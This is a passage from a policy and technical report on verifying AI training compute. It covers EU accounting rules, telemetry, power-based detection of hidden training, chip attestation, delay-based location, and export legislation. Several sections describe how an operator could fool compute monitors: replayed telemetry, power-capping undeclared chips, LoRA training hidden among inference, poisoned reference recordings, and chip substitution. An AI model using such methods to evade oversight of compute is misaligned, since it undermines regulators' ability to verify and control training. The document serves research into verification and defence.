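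### Repeated calculations

Part of the disagreement can come from how utilization is defined. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) includes only the operations that the model mathematically requires, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes all operations the chips performed, including repeated ones.

Many of these repeats are deliberate. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often store only some and have the chips recompute the rest. Recomputing the whole forward pass once adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, so for a run declared at 10^25 FLOP, the chips perform 1.33 × 10^25 operations. If memory is very tight, the chips may recompute some layers more than once. If the recomputation adds up to one and a half extra forward passes, they perform 1.5 × 10^25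 operations.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer may leave recomputation out of its total, so the declaration of 10^25 would be correct. An outsider who measured the chips' computation would find 50% more than the developer declared, and couldn't tell from that measurement alone whether the extra came from recomputation or another model. The settings in the training code would show which activations the chips recomputed, and therefore how much extra computation to expect.

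The Commission's hardware formula asks for "GPU utilisation" and doesn't specify which kind. MFU is the consistent choice, given that recomputation doesn't have to count. If the 40 percent in the running example is the MFU and the chips recomputed the forward pass once, the HFU is 53 percent, and a developer that used it would report 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. (Many monitoring tools also display a figure called GPU utilization, but this is the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all. It can be close to 100 percent when the MFU is 40, so it doesn't belong in the formula.)

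### The Commission's margin of error

Developers may use either formula, or any other method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. The European Commission allows this margin because exact figures can be hard to get, especially before training is complete. It expects developers to document their method, assumptions and the uncertainty.

In the running example, a reported 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP allows for a true total between about 2.2 × 10^25 and 4.0 × 10^25. The margin matters more near the threshold, where a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.17 × 10^25 and its estimate would still be accurate enough. The Commission can use the documentation to check whether 9 × 10^24 was the developer's best judgment or the lowest figure it could defend.

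A developer could also hide many chips within a 30 percent margin. If the other 2,000 chips in the running example had worked on the same model at the same rate, they would have added 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20 percent of the declared total. The margin covers uncertainty in the estimate and doesn't excuse a developer that knowingly leaves chips out, but a verifier couldn't detect the omission from the size of the error alone.

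### What counts toward the total

The Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This count applies when a developer checks whether its model has passed 10^25 FLOP. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters, so a developer can have two correct totals for one model.

Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They would count work that directly updates the final model's parameters, and work that produces training material specific to the model's current state. The table compares the two approaches and lists the records needed to decide each point. "Probably" marks work that the guidelines don't name but that seems to fall under the general rule.

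| Work | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned runs and failed experiments | No | No | Job logs, and saved copies of the model that show which run led to the final version |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Yes | Yes | Token counts and settings for each stage |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded samples | No, if other models could use the data | Token counts from before the developer filtered the data |
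| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No, if other models could use the data | Proof of publication |
| Generating text during reinforcement learning | Probably | Yes | Counts of all generated tokens, used or not |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | No | No | Separate job logs for teacher and student |
| Running the teacher model during distillation | Probably | Yes | The teacher's size and token counts |
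| Training a reward model, which scores answers | No | Usually not | Separate job logs |
| Testing the finished model | No | No | Job labels and dates |

The compute used to generate synthetic data can be enough to push a model over a threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the developer had an earlier model of the same size generate 8 trillion tokens and used the best 2 trillion as part of the training data. Generating all 8 trillion took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission would count all of this, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold, so the developer has to notify. Counting only the generation of the tokens it kept would give 9.4 × 10^24, and Erben and colleagues would count none of it, which leaves the total at 9 × 10^24.

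They argue that synthetic data is like human-written data because anyone can reuse it, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which model produced it. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act names synthetic data generation as something to include. Under the Commission's exception for publicly accessible data, a developer could bring its total back under the threshold by publishing the data, even though the model would not change.

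Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", can make an even bigger difference. Training a 50-billion-parameter student on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a 400-billion-parameter teacher also processes every token to show the student what to predict, that adds 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be more than twice the European threshold, although the student's own training is well below it.

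Fine-tuning has traditionally added little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training. A developer that freezes part of a model during fine-tuning saves two of the six operations for each frozen parameter, because the chips no longer calculate how to change it. Erben and colleagues would not require developers to track minor techniques in detail if together they account for less than 20 percent of the total. This exemption seems reasonable for a run at 3 × 10^25 FLOP but risky for one at 9 × 10^24.

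The Commission reasons that an abandoned run improves the final model only through what people learn from it. Restarts are less clear. Suppose the main run in the example had gone wrong on day 60 and the developer had returned to the version saved on day 50. The ten lost days would have used 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and contributed nothing to the final model, so the developer could argue for leaving them out. The hardware formula would include them unless someone subtracted them, while the model formula would leave them out if the token count covered only the training that led to the final version.

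Developers that start from an existing model have to add the compute that went into it, which their own logs won't show. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each. The Commission's rule points to a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, here 10^25 FLOP, because they think combining models adds less capability than the sum suggests. They admit that a developer could use this default to hide compute.

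A company that modifies another developer's model also needs that developer's compute total, to check whether its own compute exceeds a third of it. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the guidelines contain fallback thresholds for companies that can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure.

### Keeping and disclosing the records

For the hardware estimate, Erben and colleagues want developers to keep the cluster specifications for each stage of training, the duration and the measured utilization. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips in use and their utilization, because a full log from every chip would be unmanageable when a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour. The model estimate requires the parameter count, the number of active parameters, the token totals and the lengths of the training texts, which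 many developers regard as trade secrets.

The study recommends that regulators rely mainly on the hardware estimate because it is simple to make, covers any training technique and keeps the developer's methods confidential. A cloud provider can also confirm part of it. But the estimate works best with a definition that has few exceptions, because hardware totals don't show which operations belonged to which technique. The Commission's definition leaves out testing, reward models, failed experiments and recomputation. A developer that runs this work on the same cluster as its training has to keep separate records for each job, or count everything the chips did and accept a higher total.

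## Measuring chip use independently of the developer

The hardware estimate of training compute starts from the number of chips, the hours they ran and their utilization. A verifier that doesn't want to rely on the developer for these figures can take measurements at several points, from circuits inside the chip to a satellite overhead. Measurements taken closer to the chip are usually more detailed, but the operator has more control over them.

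| Source | What it measures | Who controls it | Main source of error | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | Operations, memory accesses, data sent to other chips | The operator, through the chip's software | The count includes repeated calculations | Reset, suppress or forge the count |
| Driver and fleet telemetry | Activity, memory use, power, temperature, clock speed | The operator, or the cloud provider if the chips are rented | A busy chip may be doing little work | Replay readings from an earlier job |
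| Scheduler and allocation logs | Which job had which chips, and when | The operator | Assigned chips may sit idle | Edit entries, or start jobs outside the scheduler |
| Billing records | Hardware and hours charged | The cloud provider | They omit chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere | Very little, unless provider and developer collude |
| Network traffic volumes | Data moving between machines | Whoever runs the network | Volume depends on how the developer splits up the job | Delay, compress or pad the traffic |
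| Power meters | Energy used by a chip, rack or building | The verifier or utility, if it owns the meter | Power per busy chip varies widely | Slow the chips down, or generate power on site |
| Heat and satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, waste heat | The verifier | They give only a rough idea of size | Use a building that looks ordinary, or go underground |

### Counters and telemetry

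An H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers relying on these counters the weakest of three designs for on-chip metering if the operator is dishonest, because they were meant for debugging and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. One of the other designs would add tamper-resistant circuits across the chip, and the other would add a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything going in and out. Neither has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

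Reading detailed counters can also slow down the workload. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) mention a monitoring system that read them with Nvidia's profiling tool and increased running time by 1,200 to 5,300 percent. Rahman and Tajdari instead collected nine readings once a second from the chip's driver, the software through which the host computer controls it. The readings included power draw, temperature, memory in use and the share of time the chip was active, and collecting them caused no measurable slowdown. None of these readings is a count of operations, so a verifier still has to assume a utilization to convert active hours into compute.

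Whether the readings can be trusted depends on who is being checked. A cloud customer normally controls its own programs but not the host computer, so the provider can read the driver without the customer's help. A company that runs its own data center controls both the programs and the driver. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that such a company could report readings it never took, or replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one.

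Telemetry may still be worth adopting as a common measurement standard. All of Nvidia's data center chips already produce these readings, which don't expose a model's weights or training data. Publicly funded clusters could publish the readings with labels for what each job was, so that researchers in different countries could test their methods on the same recordings and agree on what training looks like. AI companies have large training runs but little reason to label them for outsiders, and most independent researchers have only small runs. A public cluster can provide labeled recordings of large runs. For example, the open model Apertus was developed on Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Because the model is open, there would be few secrets to protect.

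Open telemetry would help researchers develop and calibrate their methods, but it isn't evidence against the operator that supplies it, because an operator with something to hide would either stay out or send false readings. A company might also present its participation as a substitute for inspection. Rahman and Tajdari say their own results hold only if hardware protects the readings from tampering and signs them on the way to the verifier.

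### Timing a chip's answers

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried to do without trusted counters altogether. In their scheme, a challenger sends the chip a problem, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If another job is competing for the same part of the chip, the answer comes late. They built four tests:

- A search puzzle, in which the chip scrambles one input after another until a result falls below a target. This takes a lot of memory and many parallel attempts.
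- A chain of squarings, in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up a single chain.
- A multiplication of very large matrices, which occupies the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI.
- A memory test. The challenger first stores a block of random data on the chip, and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a calculation that reads from all over the block. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it from the host computer, which is slower.

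The search and squaring tests ran on a T4, a small, older Nvidia chip, and the matrix and memory tests ran on an H100. Running a language model at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models generally delayed them more. The memory test gave the clearest result. With a 60-gigabyte block, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of on the chip, and the two groups of timings were very easy to tell apart. A model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the block off the chip and visibly delayed the answers.

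The first three tests ran continuously, which raised power use and noticeably slowed the language models. The memory test had almost no effect on power use or speed, but its block fills most of the memory of an H100, which typically has 80 gigabytes. The test would be hard to impose on an honest customer who needs that memory.

Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for a suspicious delay and give no rates of false alarms or missed jobs. Even with a threshold and known error rates, the challenger could infer from a late answer that something else was using the chip, but not how many operations the chip performed. A job that fits in the leftover memory can pass the memory test. Their scheme also allows another chip of the same model to answer in place of the one under test. In the running example, the operator could set aside some of its 2,000 undeclared H100s to answer for busy ones, unless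 the challenger tested all 12,000 at once.

### What a cloud provider can work out

A cloud provider is in a better position because it assigned the chips. Its scheduler log records when a job started, when it ended and which chips it had, and the invoice gives the hours charged. In the running example, the developer declares a run of 10,000 chips for 90 days, so both records should show 21.6 million chip-hours. The provider can then use power draw and internal network traffic to judge how hard the chips were working, choose a plausible utilization and apply the hardware formula. It doesn't need the customer's code or data for any of this.

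Ansari rates these billing and technical records as usable for oversight today, although they don't cover anything the customer runs elsewhere. A developer with its own data center may have only a scheduler log, which it can edit.

Network traffic is useful for measuring chip use mainly when it is monitored from inside the data center. During training, the chips constantly exchange updates to the model, which produces heavy, regular traffic between machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that this traffic stays on the cluster's internal network. External traffic, such as downloads of training data and copies of the finished model, is modest and irregular, and an operator can hide even that by disconnecting the cluster from outside networks. A verifier without access to the provider's records would therefore need its own tap inside the data center.

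### Telling training from inference

A training threshold doesn't cover chip-hours spent answering customers' questions, so the provider also has to know what kind of work the chips did. Classifiers are programs that sort jobs by their patterns of activity. Ansari cites some that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The activity recordings came from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster whose users weren't trying to hide what they were doing. In April 2026 Ansari warned that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on deliberately disguised jobs. Several researchers have since done so, though only on small systems.

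Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, with at most eight chips working together. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy on 30-second stretches of telemetry. It wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the stretches that contained no training. If the same rate applied to 12,000 chips that were all serving customers, about 370 would be wrongly flagged at any moment. Averaging over a day would remove random errors, but a legitimate job that resembles training might be flagged every time.

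They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. It caught every disguise it had been trained on. They also left one kind of disguise at a time out of the training and tested the classifier on that kind. In the last round, they designed disguises using knowledge of how the classifier worked. One disguise placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second stretches, so that training took up less than half of each. Detection rates for disguises like this ranged from 43 to 87 percent when the classifier hadn't seen them before. For the four disguises that spread training over several chips, the rate was at least 99.6 percent. That is encouraging, since frontier training needs thousands of chips, but the test used only eight chips in one machine.

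Rahman and Tajdari expect energy use to be the sign of training that evaders find hardest to remove, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. The ratio is correct, but to use it the verifier would also have to know how many tokens the chip processed, and the telemetry doesn't include that.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100, so their measurements didn't depend on the operator's software. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training. The classifier detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time, even when its training data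 didn't include that disguise. The fourth used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes only a small set of added parameters, and scattered the training steps among batches of inference. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the chip updates the parameters raised detection to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

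It is unclear how well such a classifier works on another laboratory's recordings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs that hid training beside inference, but it also labeled all of the prompt reading, an ordinary part of inference, as training. The version not trained on disguises made few such mistakes but missed one of the hidden runs completely.

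Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The verifier records the current a chip draws while doing its declared work, then flags any later readings that look different. On one H200 running a very small model, this flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches containing training, under five kinds of disguise. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The disguises did not include the LoRA trick. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, so an undeclared physics simulation would also trigger one.

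The weak point is the reference recording. Kimpson used 340 five-second stretches of declared work to set the alarm level. Adding 18 stretches of training (90 seconds) made the monitor miss the hardest hidden run entirely, with no extra alarms to warn the verifier. An inspector would have to be sure that the operator wasn't training anything during the recording.

### From energy to chip-hours and back

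Most verifiers won't be able to attach a probe to every chip. A meter on the building's power supply is more realistic, and the running example illustrates what it could establish.

An H100 in a data center server draws up to 700 watts. Suppose the rest of the server, the network and the cooling add 300 watts per chip, for a total of 1 kilowatt. This fits the figure in *How to Catch a GPU* of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 such chips. Ninety days are 2,160 hours. If the other 2,000 chips are switched off, the declared run should use:

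10,000 chips × 1 kW × 2,160 hours = 21.6 million kWh

Suppose the meter shows exactly that. To work back to chip-hours, the verifier has to divide by the power per busy chip, which it doesn't know. The chips may have averaged less than 700 watts, and the overhead depends on the cooling, the weather and the age of the building.

| Average chip power | Overhead per chip | Total per chip | Chip-hours implied by 21.6 million kWh |
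|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 400 W | 1,100 W | 19.6 million |
| 700 W | 300 W | 1,000 W | 21.6 million (the declared run) |
| 533 W | 300 W | 833 W | 25.9 million (all 12,000 chips, all 90 days) |
| 500 W | 200 W | 700 W | 30.9 million (more than the building can supply) |

The reading fits the declaration exactly, but it also fits a building in which every undeclared chip worked around the clock. The operator would only have to limit each chip to about 533 watts, which its software allows, and accept somewhat slower work. Metering the overhead separately would only partly help. If the verifier knew that the overhead was exactly 300 watts per chip, it could rule out the 19.6 million but not the 25.9 million.

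Converting energy into operations is harder still. The energy that a chip needs for one operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values it is multiplying, and the operator controls all of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation this leaves room for, assuming a perfect meter and declared work that really took place:

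Hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × spread in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The spread is the difference between the most and the least energy that a declared operation could plausibly take. A cheating operator can do the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work, because the verifier has to allow for the declared work being inefficient. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so either the spread or the free time limits it, whichever allows less.

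With measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, they found that in the worst case a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's peak capacity in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit.) This is a cautious upper bound, but they also found that a schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. The upper bound fell to 0.059 times capacity when they gave the verifier every additional capability they considered, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions. If that best case held for the 12,000 H100s, a developer could still hide about 5.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, more than half of the European threshold.

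### Power patterns, heat and satellite images

A building's power meter may be better at detecting training than at measuring how much is taking place. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference does not produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks the rhythm even as it drifts. The method needs at least two power readings per second, so the data in an ordinary electricity bill is not enough.

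The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with false alarms in 1 percent of observations without a main training run. The most effective of eight disguises varied the amount of work in each step and hid training in up to 73 percent of observations. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, training this way also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. All the power data was simulated, so these figures still need testing at a real data center. Other jobs with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

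A verifier with no access to the building has to rely on the electricity utility's records or satellite images. Nearly all the power that chips use turns into heat, so infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center. But a load of 10 megawatts is not unusual enough to identify a building as an AI data center, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, and an operator can keep the load off the utility's records by generating its own power. The two sources complement each other, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw a suspicious amount of electricity. In the running example, they might lead a verifier to a second building that the operator hadn't mentioned, but they couldn't show whether the first was running 10,000 chips or 12,000.

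## Confirming which chips exist, where they are and what software they run

A power meter can't distinguish 10,000 busy chips from 12,000 slower ones, but attestation can identify each chip by having it sign a message with a key that no other chip has. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors use attestation to confirm the serial numbers they read off the hardware, because a smuggler may be able to forge a label. Attestation also fixes a weakness in the timing tests of Monfared and colleagues, where one H100 could answer in place of another.

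### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation, which needs no visit to the building, has five steps:

1. At the factory, the maker gives the chip its secret key, which never leaves the chip. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to produce them.
2. Each time the chip starts, it measures its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. A measurement here is a hash, a short number calculated from the whole program. Changing even one character of the program produces a different hash.
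3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip combines this number with its measurements, signs the result with the secret key and returns it.
5. The verifier checks that the signature is valid, that the certificate comes from the maker and that the random number is the one it just sent. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the maker's own hashes of genuine firmware.

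Without the random number, an operator could record a valid reply and send it again after selling the chip. A genuine chip with altered firmware would pass if there were no reference values.

Nvidia generates the reference values when it builds each version of its chips' firmware. It also runs an online service that compares a chip's reply with those values and returns a pass or a fail. According to the company, a pass means that the configuration is both unaltered and up to date, so a fail could mean only that the operator skipped an update.

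Suppose a verifier challenges every chip in the running example. If it receives 12,000 valid replies, signed with 12,000 different keys, the operator has at least 12,000 genuine chips. But if only 10,000 reply, the verifier can't rule out that the operator has switched others off or disconnected them from the network. Attestation is therefore much better at detecting an operator that claims chips it doesn't have than one that hides some.

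To detect hidden chips, the verifier needs a list of chips from another source. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry of serial numbers and owners. If the registry showed 12,000 chips at the site and only 10,000 replied, the verifier could ask about the other 2,000. The registry would be hard to keep accurate because many chips pass through server builders, distributors and small resellers before they reach a data center. Avellar and Grunewald concede that tracking resales in third countries would require cooperation from foreign governments and companies that may not be feasible everywhere.

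### What confidential computing adds

Attesting an H100, which is a graphics processing unit (GPU), confirms that its firmware is genuine but doesn't identify the program that trains or runs a model. That program starts on the server's ordinary processor and sends only the heavy arithmetic to the GPU.

Confidential computing extends the check to the program. The processor sets aside and encrypts an area of memory called a trusted execution environment. Nothing else on the machine can read this area, not even the software the operator uses to run the server. The processor also measures what it loads there at the start and includes the measurement in its signed reply.

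A GPU can join the protected environment. Intel describes the GPU's environment as an extension of the processor's, and its attestation-checking service accepts H100s singly or in groups. The program checks the GPU's attestation and then opens an encrypted connection to it. The GPU blocks the rest of the server from reading its memory. A verifier can then establish that a genuine processor is running a particular program and that this program is using a genuine H100. The operator can stop the program but shouldn't be able to alter it without being detected.

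Chip makers developed confidential computing to protect customers' data from cloud providers, but it can also keep information from a verifier. If a developer trains a model in a protected environment on rented chips, the provider can't see the code. The attestation doesn't help much unless the developer discloses the program, because a hash doesn't show what an unknown program does. A regulator that wants to use confidential computing therefore has to get the code as well, or agree with the developer on a reviewer who may see it.

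Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated these protections on several processors. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design their products to withstand physical attacks of that kind. That answer is less reassuring to a verifier than to a customer worried about hackers, because the company under suspicion may own the building and have unrestricted physical access to the servers.

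### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Attestation shows which chip replied, and the time the reply takes can show roughly where the chip is. The verifier sends the random number from a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

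Greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Suppose the data center in the running example is in Malaysia and the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out China. It doesn't rule out Singapore, southern Thailand or much of Indonesia. A 2-millisecond reply limits the distance to 200 km, which excludes Singapore and Thailand. A cautious verifier could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because no signal can travel faster. The 10-millisecond limit then becomes 1,500 km, which still excludes China.

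Real connections are slower than the formula assumes because cables rarely follow a straight line, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the calculated distance unless the verifier can subtract it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light travels that distance through fiber and back in about a third of a millisecond, so the landmark server would have to be close to the chip and the verifier would have to know the signing time very precisely.

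For export control, the country a chip is in usually matters more than the building. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers communication delay the most promising basis for locating chips. GPS is much more precise, but IAPS judges that an operator could falsify it more easily.

A long delay is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a nearby chip on a slow connection also replies late. A short delay can be misleading if someone has extracted the secret key from the chip, or has tampered with the network or the landmark servers, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge a determined operator could. They recommend registering each chip at a specific location, so that a reply from anywhere else stands out, and placing many landmark servers near countries with a high risk of chip diversion.

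The method also works only when a chip is running and connected. A chip in transit or storage between the factory and the data center can't reply, so the verifier gets no alert if a smuggler diverts it. At most, someone with a registry could notice that a chip due in Malaysia in March still hadn't replied by June.

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million and the cost of running the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They take these figures from the earlier work at IAPS, although its main finding is a lower total of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. The lower figure may be based on far fewer servers. Either way, the cost is small for a large chip maker. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion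 in three months from selling less advanced chips to China, and even $12.5 million is only about half a percent of that.

CSET found delay-based location more cost-effective than physical inspections, but thought a small number of inspections should supplement it. This seems right, because an inspector can investigate a chip that has stopped responding.

So far there is a rudimentary prototype on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own system, which would time messages to servers that Nvidia runs and would start with its newer Blackwell chips.

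### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some way of tracking exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and other representatives introduced a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the draft excluded consumer hardware and avoided language suggesting a mandatory kill switch for disabling chips remotely.

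The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips abroad, meaning one that can reliably show whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a periodic audit at the customer's site, so Commerce could comply with this version without requiring any chip to report its location.

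Rehman, who writes without legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an operator could remove incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Commerce could fix this when it writes the detailed requirements, as the bill doesn't forbid random visits. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists another provision, which would require chip makers to report credible information about diversion. This could help however Commerce decides to track the chips, because chip makers hear from customers and resellers with whom the government has no contact.

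Much of the opposition concerned feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports Representative Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course the company could do it, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed the conversation. However, CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The H100 prototype also suggests that the basic function works, but nobody has shown how it performs across all exported chips when some of their owners are trying to defeat it.

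On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill. Eastland reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, that Scott's was the last approval the measure needed and that it had changed little. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of December 4, they had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland expects the act to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so Commerce would still choose the method.

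The act would help officials find a diverted chip but wouldn't let them switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own requirement on November 30, 2026, three days before Scott's decision. It will require "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States. Nvidia says the tool "enables customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It will also continue to check at customers' sites that chips are where they should be.

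Fleet Intelligence is mainly a maintenance service. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the chips' power draw, temperature, activity and errors so the operator can find overheating or idle hardware. It can't change settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so customers can see what it collects. Nvidia introduced the service in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026.

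News reports differ on who checks the chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the tool lets Nvidia verify chips' identity and location, but Nvidia's statement mentions only customers doing so. Tom's Hardware described the agent as software that the customer installs, which could suggest that the data stay with the customer.

According to Nvidia's technical post, the agent streams its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, where customers view them on a dashboard. For the integrity check, which runs daily or on demand, the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. Nvidia also gathers anonymous fault data from all the chips. The company therefore receives the information, but it hasn't said that it will use the data to look for smuggled chips or pass any of it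 to BIS without a customer's involvement. In an audit, BIS might see only a report that the customer downloaded.

It is less clear how the service determines location. The technical post doesn't mention response delays. It describes "compute zones", which are groups of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. These zones would be poor evidence of location if the operator types it in when enrolling the servers. According to Infobae, Nvidia had told Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but the November statement doesn't name a method either, and it gives no start date for the requirement. Until Nvidia explains the method, a verifier shouldn't assume that Fleet Intelligence offers the protection of delay-based location.

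Fleet Intelligence supports the 12,000 H100s in the running example, which belong to the Hopper generation, but it provides attestation only for the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The operator's dashboard could therefore list all 12,000 chips without cryptographic proof that any of them was genuine. H100s do support attestation, as Intel's service shows, so a verifier could ask for it separately.

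### What coverage of 100,000 chips shows

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, about eight times the number in the running example. This is good evidence that the agent works at large scale and that operators can tolerate it, though a single very large cluster can contain 100,000 GPUs.

The figure can't show how well the tool detects diversion, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. Judging that would require knowing what share of exported chips the 100,000 represent, how many are outside the United States and how many are recent enough for attestation. It would also help to know how many checks have failed, and why. Nvidia's announcement includes none of this. The tool was also optional until now, and a company that smuggles chips is unlikely to have volunteered to send Nvidia its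 data.

Making the tool compulsory should reach some less willing foreign neoclouds, but the announcement doesn't extend the requirement to US-based neoclouds or to companies that run chips only for themselves. A neocloud could also install the agent on 10,000 chips and leave it off another 2,000. Nvidia might notice if it had sold all 12,000 directly, but it would first have to trace any that came through resellers.

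Honest companies have a reason to cooperate if doing so helps them buy chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, an executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026) that the company would gladly adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if it helped get customers approved. The executive worried, however, about extra delays for customers who had already passed background checks.

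### From a genuine chip to a measured amount of use

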